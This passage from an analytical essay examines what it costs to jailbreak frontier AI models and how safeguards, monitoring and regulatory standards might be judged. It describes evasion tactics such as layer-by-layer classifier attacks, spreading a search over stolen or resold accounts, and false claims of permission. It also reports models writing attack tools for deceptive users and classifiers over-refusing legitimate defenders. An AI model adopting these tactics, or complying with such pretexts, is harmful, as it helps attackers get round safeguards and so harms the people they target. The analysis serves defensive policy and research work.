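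The $330 covers only running the finished program, which took months of research to develop. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. The program attacked only the classifiers. To get past the main model's own refusals, the team used a simple jailbreak that a person had found. The institute considers this step much easier than getting past the classifiers. The accounts were also exempt from bans.

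The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and built specific mitigations. The results therefore describe the systems as they were in November 2025. Anthropic began its month-long trial of the successor on December 1, four days after the date of the version that Davies and colleagues attacked, so the scores don't show how well the successor would have resisted the attack. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will stop the attack, because it exploits general features of how classifiers work.

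Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people, for whom weeks of expert work is a serious obstacle. That obstacle would disappear if somebody published a working attack program. Coding agents may also shorten the work, since they have already improved other attack algorithms, though in those cases they had much fuller access to the target.

### What the flags reveal

A search like this yields information only if the classifier blocks some queries and allows others, so it can't avoid leaving blocked queries in the developer's logs. The institute therefore recommends batch-level monitoring.

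Suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, and the developer closes an account after 100 flags. Both figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. The search would then produce 330,000 flags and use up 3,300 accounts, each lasting about 200 queries. In general, if a search makes Q queries, the classifier flags a share f of them and an account survives k flags, the attacker needs

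Q·f/k accounts

If a replacement account costs a and a query costs c, the average cost of a try rises from c to c + f·a/k. At a hypothetical $1 an account, the search would cost about $3,600 instead of $330. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $100, the search would cost about $330,000. A failed try would no longer be almost free, and the attacker's budget would depend far more on the price of accounts than on the price of queries.

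An attacker could reduce the number of flags by making more queries that are likely to pass. If the classifier flagged only 1% of queries, each would carry at most 0.08 bits of information instead of 1. The attacker would need about 12 times as many queries to learn as much, but would set off a quarter as many flags and lose about 820 accounts. It is unknown whether a real search could be that efficient. A developer can guard against this tactic by also watching for unusual volume and near-identical text, which might let it close hundreds of linked accounts before any of them reaches 100 flags.

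Account monitoring is much better at detecting the search for a jailbreak than its later use. A finished jailbreak triggers few flags, and anyone who copies it from a forum has no record of failed attempts. But a developer that notices the search early can retrain the classifier on the attacker's best attempts.

### Stolen and resold accounts

Some organisations already run far more than 3,300 accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic described resale services that spread customers' requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts. According to The Hacker News (2026), one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Closing accounts one by one may therefore not stop a well-organised attacker. However, these customers wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, so the case doesn't show that anyone has used such a network to search for jailbreaks.

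Attackers can also use somebody else's account. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes criminals who hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that the security firm Mandiant and Google's threat researchers found cases in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. A $330 search would be hard to notice in a bill that large, and the attacker wouldn't be the one paying it. Closing the account would also cut off the company that owns it.

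Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now lists illegal resellers among the reasons AI-assisted hacking has become cheaper. Resale weakens monitoring further, because one account may carry requests from many unrelated people, and a developer that sees only the account can't easily tell which of them is looking for a jailbreak.

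### Records that customers don't want kept

A developer has to store requests to compare them over time. Some business customers used Claude under "zero data retention" terms, so Anthropic didn't store their prompts or the answers. In June 2026, the company began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Best-of-N as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log records each access.

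Banks and other regulated firms found even this hard to accept, because strict rules govern who may see some of their information. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans them for patterns of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees.

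This should work well against stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It offers less protection if the attacker works for the customer and can intercept the warnings. An attacker who spreads a search across accounts stolen from several companies would also leave only part of the pattern in each company's records.

While the new system rolls out, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with no data retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to this traffic, but there is no stored history to check for a slow jailbreak search.

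### Innocent people who set off flags

Legitimate researchers can look a lot like attackers. If a classifier blocked 17.9% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, as one of Anthropic's did before retraining, a toxicologist who asked 20 such questions a day would reach a limit of 100 flags in about four weeks, and someone studying jailbreaks would reach it much sooner.

Even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people running automated searches. A detector might flag 99 of those 100, along with one in every 10,000 of the rest, or about 1,000 innocent accounts. More than nine in ten flagged accounts would then be innocent, so the developer would need further evidence before closing them.

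A developer can require stronger evidence to punish a user than to block an answer. This matters more for classifiers that err on the side of blocking, as Claude Fable 5's do, because their flags are weaker evidence that a user meant harm.

Published figures on bans are weak evidence of how often developers ban accounts by mistake. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of all kinds. Users made 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The true error rate could be higher than 0.4%, because some wrongly banned users may not have appealed. It is probably lower than 11%, since wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal than those who broke the rules.

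### Attacks prepared elsewhere

Monitoring also can't count failures on somebody else's system, such as an open-weight model with similar classifiers on which the attacker practises first.

Practising this way is especially useful if the attacker can beat the layers one at a time. Suppose a system has three layers that fail independently, and each lets through one random attempt in 1,000. Getting past all three at once by luck would take about a billion attempts, while finding a way past each one separately would take about 3,000, provided the three solutions still work when combined.

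McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, showed that an attacker can defeat layers of defence one at a time. They protected an open-weight Qwen model with input and output classifiers. An existing attack not designed to get past the classifiers never succeeded on the most clearly harmful requests, while one that dealt with each layer in turn succeeded on 71% of them. The attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt, so a service can make such an attack harder by hiding that information.

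When McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on a different system and sent it to the target without testing it there first, it succeeded on 33% of requests. The classifiers were small open models, and an attacker would have more trouble finding a good stand-in for a company's private ones. But an attack that works on a third of requests the first time would draw far too few flags to reach a limit of 100.

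## What does a jailbreak cost, and what do real attackers spend?

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed might prefer an attack prepared elsewhere, like McKenzie and colleagues', to one that works more often but needs a long search on the target. Success rates don't reflect this advantage, because an answer obtained on the first try counts the same as one obtained on the ten-thousandth.

### Cost per success

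The simplest correction is to divide spending by successes. Suppose an attacker works through n requests and spends b on each on average, including those that never succeed. The total bill is n·b and the number of successes is n·ASR, so

expected cost per success = b/ASR

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, grade defences by dividing the attacker's cost per success with the defence by the cost per success without it. A result of 5 means the defence makes each success five times as expensive.

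Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the success rate but take points off for persistence. Each request scores

max(0, S − 0.2·(K/N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of tries after the first, and N is the most the attack allows. The average over all requests is called ASR_STEP. They count tries on the target, not computing time, because each try gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

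The two measures can give conflicting results. In this invented example, an attacker tries each of 100 requests either once or up to 100 times, stopping at the first success. Every success in the longer search comes on the 25th try. The last column shows the results with a defence that halves the number of successes.

| | One try each | Up to 100 tries | Up to 100 tries, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
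| Successes (ASR) | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| ASR_STEP | 20% | 59% | 30% |
| Tries per success | 5 | 92 | 258 |

ASR_STEP hardly differs from the plain success rate here because it doesn't deduct for tries spent on requests that never succeed. Those make up 4,000 of the 5,500 tries in the middle column, and they also cost money and show up in the developer's logs. A success on the last permitted try still scores 0.8. In Menon and Cheng's results, every score for the PAIR attack is exactly 0.8 times its success rate because they ran PAIR to its full 20 rounds each time, so the measure added no information about how quickly PAIR works.

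Tries per success gives a better idea of the effort an attack takes. In the example, the defence halves the success rate but multiplies the tries per success by 2.8, because more requests use up the full 100 tries. The average can still mislead someone who wants one particular answer. A method that averages five tries per success is useless to them if their question is among the 80 it never answers.

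The ratio also becomes unstable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues trained a small Llama model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation, then tested it with seven attacks on 120 harmful requests. The effort per success rose between 3-fold and 12-fold for six attacks and 122-fold for the seventh, whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%. That is two successes out of 120, and a third would have cut the increase to about 81-fold. The units also vary, since Miah and colleagues measure effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in whole attempts for others. *Risk Under Pressure* avoids this problem by converting everything to compute, but compute used outside the target model doesn't raise the attacker's risk of getting caught.

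### Prices for four leading models

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, reports the cost of searching for jailbreaks in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, sending several hundred thousand prompts in all. The harmful requests covered five domains, which were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

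Each combination was first tested on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 others, and if it passed again, on all 72. To count as universal, it had to succeed on at least 75% of the 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
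| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

For Grok 4.5, the figure for hacking alone was $24. It can be lower than the overall figure of $58 because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts only once in the overall figure but counts in the figure for each of those domains.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as effective in every domain, but the technical report contradicts this. None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. The older Grok 4.3 had ten, all found by the expert, so its developer appears to have strengthened the defenses in biology while leaving those in other domains about as weak as before, or weaker. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave,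 offers two explanations: developers started with biology, and dangerous questions are easier to separate from ordinary ones in that field.

About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert hadn't tailored these combinations to any one model and mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more efficiently. Someone who already knows which techniques work could therefore spend much less than the random search cost.

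### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are simply FAR.AI's spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That is a poor estimate for an attacker who needs only one, particularly if many of the 63 are variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. The attacker tries each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103. With simplified symbols, the expected cost is

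c · (8 + 95s) · (1/u) · d

Here c is the price of a prompt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, u is the chance that a combination passes both checks, and d is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose a prompt costs five cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, 1% pass both, and d is 1.5. The attacker sends an average of 17.5 prompts per combination and tries 100 combinations, which costs $87.50, or about $131 after the correction. Without the quick first check, the same search would cost more than $770.

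By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Biology is again the exception for both models. Grok's weakest domain also depends on the method. Hacking is the cheapest to jailbreak by simple division, but the most expensive of the four breakable domains for an attacker who stops after one jailbreak.

The $14,000 figure ($14,200 before rounding) comes from the same method. When no combination works, Timm and colleagues use the 3/n rule to set an upper limit on the success rate and calculate the cost from that limit. The result is identical for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break. It is also an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less.

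FAR.AI's description of the spread in prices as more than a hundredfold compares $14,200, calculated by the stricter method, with $58, calculated by simple division. Using the stricter method for both prices gives a gap of at least 69-fold to 139-fold for Grok and 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini. The ranking of the models deserves more trust than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

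The main caveat is that every attack was static, because adapting every combination to the replies would have cost too much. The $14,200 is therefore a lower limit for one kind of search, and an adaptive search might cost less. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent about $330 on its adaptive search against an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers. The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the attacker's time.

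Another problem is that the automatic judges miss some successful jailbreaks. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that the judges had missed 24% of the successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of the successes for every biology jailbreak, one that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must be lower for some jailbreaks, since ten passed in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Missed successes are less likely to explain the clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the human checkers found no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 answers from those companies' earlier models.

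FAR.AI tested the models in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026, and showed the companies its full results before publishing. It plans to update the leaderboard as the companies release new models, so these prices apply to the summer of 2026.

### The price in expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. It found that the time needed for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two systems released six months apart, from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and they get answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

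The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, so it doesn't establish a rate of improvement. The tasks also differed, because the 10-minute attacker found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attacker had to invent a new attack. If the inventor published that attack, the next person would need closer to 10 minutes until the developer fixed the weakness.

More recent estimates are higher for the best-defended systems. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. At the $520 an hour that Anthropic once used to set its bounty, two 40-hour weeks would cost about $41,600. Even the 10-minute job would cost $87 at that rate, more than the $58 of computing in FAR.AI's headline figure for Grok. Computing is therefore the smaller part of the cost for anyone who has to invent an attack by hand. If an attack program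 were published, computing would be the larger part for everyone except the program's author.

### What attackers' own records show

All these prices are for a reusable jailbreak, and many criminals don't seem to need one. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed. The logs came from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the equipment, and the model complied. Some attackers described the work as a security exercise, and others split it into harmless-looking pieces over several sessions. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the logs.

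One attacker who understood little about programming asked a model for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test home defences, and the model wrote it. It began to object only when the attacker was trying to connect what seemed to be nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The attacker already had the basic tool by then, but had to keep arguing to get it repaired. In another case, a model described a mass-mailing scheme as close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients had once signed up to his site.

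These people spent little on getting past safeguards, mostly time in conversation. The attacker with the televisions had to keep spending that time, as attackers do in Clymer and colleagues' model when every request needs its own jailbreak. Lack of skill was a larger obstacle. Talos found that novices ended up with crude tools they could barely improve, while experts built remarkably capable ones.

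SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes several independent operators who got models to write working attack code by claiming it was for a security exercise. But the models copied wording from this pretext into passwords and other parts of the attack, where defenders could look for it.

Talos's sample is biased because it contains only people careless enough to leave their logs exposed. More careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. Talos also doesn't report how many tries each success took or how many people gave up, so nobody can calculate a cost per success from its findings. A false claim of ownership may not count as a jailbreak if the model's rules allow help with testing one's own equipment. The same claim should be much less useful for getting help with a nerve agent, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make a nerve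 agent.

Some groups do put effort into jailbreaking. Gleave cites Cambridge research that found that the terrorist group Boko Haram used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells trained one another in jailbreaking. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that jailbreaks for Claude models are also offered for sale on Telegram, and that a Russian-speaking hacker boasted of bypassing Claude Fable 5's built-in instructions a day after its release. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, so the offers are better evidence of demand than of working jailbreaks.

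### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker can also avoid a difficult jailbreak by using a different model. Talos saw one attacker give up on a model that refused and switch to an uncensored one, which complied.

Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, measured how much such a switch can help. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of six models with 1,849 human-written prompts, which used 20 tactics to get help with hacking. An open-weight model gave harmful answers most often, on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

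With one try per prompt, a 44% success rate means about 2.3 prompts for each harmful answer. Every closed model took more than 6, and the best two took more than 100. The test probably understates what a persistent attacker could get, because nobody followed up a refusal. A language model judged the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but only an enormous judging error could explain the gap between 44% and less than 1%.

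Whether switching makes sense depends on how much worse the other model is. Suppose a jailbreak for the best model costs $14,000 and one for a weaker model costs $100. The attacker should pay for the more expensive jailbreak only if the best model's extra ability is worth more than $13,900 to them. It clearly isn't for an ordinary phishing email, so strong safeguards on the best model do little to prevent phishing. They do much more against projects that only the best model can help with.

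Attackers usually turn to open-weight models, because the developers can't monitor users, ban them or repair downloaded copies. Davies says his team found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. It left these models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. Attackers don't necessarily need an open-weight model, though, because UK AISI found that the less well-defended closed systems took about as little time to break.

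Safeguards on a leading model can therefore delay misuse even if they can't prevent it. UK AISI cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability and its safeguards hold, most attackers have to wait about that long for an unguarded model with the same ability. Hospitals, software companies and governments can use that time to prepare, but they lose almost all of it if the safeguards fail in the first week.

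Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in Talos's logs mostly used closed models. That makes sense if claiming to have permission is usually enough to get help, because the hackers get a better model for almost no extra effort. If closed models were stricter, they would have to work harder or accept a less capable model.

The same pressure affects defenders. Gleave says that OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, because closed models refused to help. Oathout and colleagues similarly argue that when a model refuses to explain how a port scanner works, the developer who asked loses the help, while an attacker gets it from a more permissive model.

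### Does a jailbroken model become less capable?

A jailbreak can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. If the request arrives in a cipher, for example, the model has to decode it while working out the answer. Researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy the "jailbreak tax". A model that answers 80% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60% with one has lost 25% of its accuracy.

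In early measurements from 2025, Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. PAIR and TAP caused the heaviest losses. The tests used Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old models.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers repeated the measurement in May 2026 with 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, and kept the best result from ten ways of asking for each answer. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

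Stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken, partly because they are better at decoding. They could read several elaborate ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks without a cipher reduced the stronger models' performance by less than 10% in most cases. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore usually get more from jailbreaking the stronger model than from using the weaker one without a jailbreak, provided the jailbreak wasn't too expensive.

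Getting past a strong classifier doesn't have to reduce accuracy much either. When the researchers ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. On 25 harmful biology questions, the classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. These figures include any attempts that the model itself refused, so the share of useful answers may have been lower. Versions of the attack that were better at fooling the classifier didn't reduce accuracy further.

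The new results don't fully overturn the old ones. All 28 jailbreaks used fixed templates, so the researchers didn't retest attacks like PAIR and TAP, which had the heaviest losses in 2025. They tested only Anthropic's models, and they assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least.

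Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long project. Suppose someone needs ten correct answers from a model that is normally right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all ten is 35% without a jailbreak, 16% with a jailbreak that reduces accuracy by 7.7%, and 0.6% with one that reduces it by 33.1%. An attacker who can recognise a wrong answer can ask again, so the loss mostly hurts novices, who can't check what they are told.

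Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on tasks with many steps than on single answers. In a preliminary test on such a task, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%. Talos's attackers mostly used models for this kind of work, but a short claim of permission probably reduces the model's ability very little. It gives the model nothing to decode, and the losses in Anthropic's tests generally grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added.

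## What standard should safeguards meet if some jailbreak can always be found?

If experts can break any safeguard given enough time, developers and governments can't require a model to be unbreakable before release. They need another way to decide when safeguards are good enough. Anthropic and the US government had not agreed on one in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came off the market three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak.

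### Three days of availability

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions.

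According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, including in an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. Its stated goal was to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them on a large scale.

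On the evening of June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled the models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

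The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had given Fable 5 software containing known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the fixes showed where the flaws were. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter in a call with the White House.

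### How serious was the bypass?

Little of the government's reasoning is public. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials thought foreign adversaries could jailbreak the model if American researchers could. That worry was reasonable, because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and somebody had got past them within days despite all the earlier testing. Officials couldn't yet know whether a variation of the same approach would unlock something much worse.

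Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every company.

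Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon report, didn't think the researchers had bypassed anything. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, she says that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is routine defensive work. She argues that no one can remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls.

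Moussouris is right that a repair reveals where the flaw is. But this also supports part of the government's concern, because it means no classifier can cleanly separate help for defenders from help for attackers. The practical question is how much an attacker gains. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows this for the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic describes as relatively simple. It doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by giving Fable 5 code with flaws that only a Mythos-level model could find.

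Outsiders can't settle this. When Moussouris wrote, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, and Anthropic had chosen her. Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an anonymous Axios source who suggested that the choice of Moussouris had angered the administration. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had motivated the order. Neither the source's claim nor Warner's question is strong evidence of the government's motive.

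### What changed before Fable 5 returned

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the department had just judged inadequate, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

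The 99% figure covers one known technique. If each attempt still has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It hasn't said how well the classifier works against people who change the technique to avoid it.

The repair made the service worse for legitimate users because the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't published how much more. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, which is a smaller loss for users than a refusal. But Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the repair probably took little away from attackers.

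Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do routine debugging all day and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also fears that other American developers will make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders.

### Four possible standards

The government and Anthropic had not agreed on a standard and were applying different ones. The table shows what four possible standards would have meant for Fable 5 on June 12.

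| Standard | Did Fable 5 meet it? | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| No known jailbreak | No | Withdrawal until Anthropic had stopped the bypass |
| No universal jailbreak | Yes, as far as anyone knew | Continued testing, but no withdrawal |
| A minimum cost to the attacker | Depends on the minimum and on what the attacker gets | An agreed price, and enough testing to support it |
| An acceptable level of expected harm | Probably, if Anthropic's comparison holds | A quick check of that comparison, plus monitoring and repair |

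The directive came close to enforcing the first standard. That standard is the easiest to apply, since one working example proves a violation, and it may suit abilities so dangerous that a single answer could cause a disaster. For other abilities, it would keep models offline much of the time. If people found ten minor jailbreaks a month and each took three days to fix, at least one would be unfixed 63% of the time, by the same calculation as for the repair cycle. Even the repaired Fable 5 would fail a strict version, because the Amazon technique still works occasionally.

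A ban on models with known jailbreaks also penalizes developers for looking for them. A company that pays for thousands of hours of red-teaming will know of more jailbreaks than one that ignores the reports it receives. Researchers might hesitate to report a small problem if the report could shut down a service that millions of people use.

A standard requiring that nobody has found a universal jailbreak avoids most of these problems, and Fable 5 would have stayed available under it. But the result depends heavily on how long people look. The 1,000-hour bounty found no universal jailbreak, which by the 3/n rule is still compatible with one every 333 hours. If the public spent 10,000 hours on the model in its first week, it could find as many as 30. UK AISI's early progress suggested that skilled testers might need less time than the bounty participants had.

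This standard can also miss a serious narrow jailbreak. A method that helps with only one kind of attack, such as disabling power stations, isn't universal, but a government would have good reason to act on it. Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so the standard also needs a rule for what happens then. Without one, it becomes a ban on known jailbreaks with a higher threshold for which ones count.

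Under a minimum-cost standard, a regulator might require that finding a universal jailbreak cost at least $100,000 on average. A developer can support such a claim with a clean test, but the test has to be expensive. If testers spend S dollars on independent tries that cost c dollars each, they make S/c tries. When all of them fail, the chance of success per try is at most about 3c/S, so the average cost of a success is at least

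c ÷ (3c/S) = S/3

To show that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million, testers have to spend $3 million without finding one. The 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 were worth $520,000 at the $520 an hour that Anthropic once used to set its bounty. That supports a minimum jailbreak cost of about $173,000, which would meet a $100,000 threshold but not a $1 million one. The calculation again assumes that attackers are no better than the testers, and once somebody publishes a working method, the cost for everyone else falls sharply.

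The regulator also has to specify what the attacker must get for the money. Amazon's researchers got past the classifier with a simple request, so the price of *some* bypass was close to zero. Their report doesn't show that they obtained help that weaker models couldn't provide, so it gives no price for that help.

### Counting the expected harm

The fourth standard takes account of what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. In a simple version,

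expected harm per day = λ · τ · m · h

As in the model of the repair cycle, λ is the daily rate of new jailbreaks and τ is the number of days each one works. m is the number of harmful uses per day of each working jailbreak, and h is the average harm each use adds beyond what the attacker could do with other tools.

Suppose people find one jailbreak a month, each works for ten days before the developer fixes it, and attackers use it three times a day, causing $10,000 of extra harm each time. The expected extra harm is $10,000 a day. Fixing each jailbreak within three days would reduce that to $3,000, even if the model is just as easy to jailbreak. Closing attackers' accounts sooner would also reduce it, because they would use each jailbreak fewer times.

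Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 was close to this standard. The company argued that layers of safeguards, monitoring and 30 days of stored records made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. If weaker models could do everything the bypass allowed, h was almost zero and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm.

The same standard can justify the government's first reaction. In an invented example, officials see a 1% chance that a bypass has unlocked abilities that would cause $500 million of harm a day, or an expected $5 million a day. If withdrawing the model costs its users $2 million a day, a temporary suspension is sensible. Once tests reduce the chance to one in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $50,000 a day, and the suspension costs more than the harm it would prevent. On these numbers, how long the suspension stays justified depends on how quickly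 someone can run the tests. Anthropic was already reporting on June 12 that other models could find the same flaws, and the controls lasted another 18 days.

This is the most sensible of the four standards, because it gives credit for quick repairs and distinguishes harmless bypasses from dangerous ones. But it is also the easiest to manipulate, because nobody can measure h well for a rare disaster and the developer holds most of the evidence about λ, τ and m. The comparison with other tools can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If each new model only has to add little to what the others already offer, all of them can become more dangerous while each one meets the standard.

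A workable rule could combine the standards. It could require models to reach a minimum level of jailbreaking difficulty before release, base the response to later jailbreaks on expected harm, and reserve immediate withdrawal for jailbreaks that give attackers something seriously harmful they can't get elsewhere. This rule would probably have led to a few days of urgent testing for Fable 5 while the model stayed available.

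### FAR.AI's minimum

FAR.AI published a more modest standard along with its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues argue that deciding how much security is enough requires difficult judgements about attackers and risks, but setting a minimum is much easier. Under their Minimal Standard, a model should withstand common attacks that other companies' deployed defences already stop.

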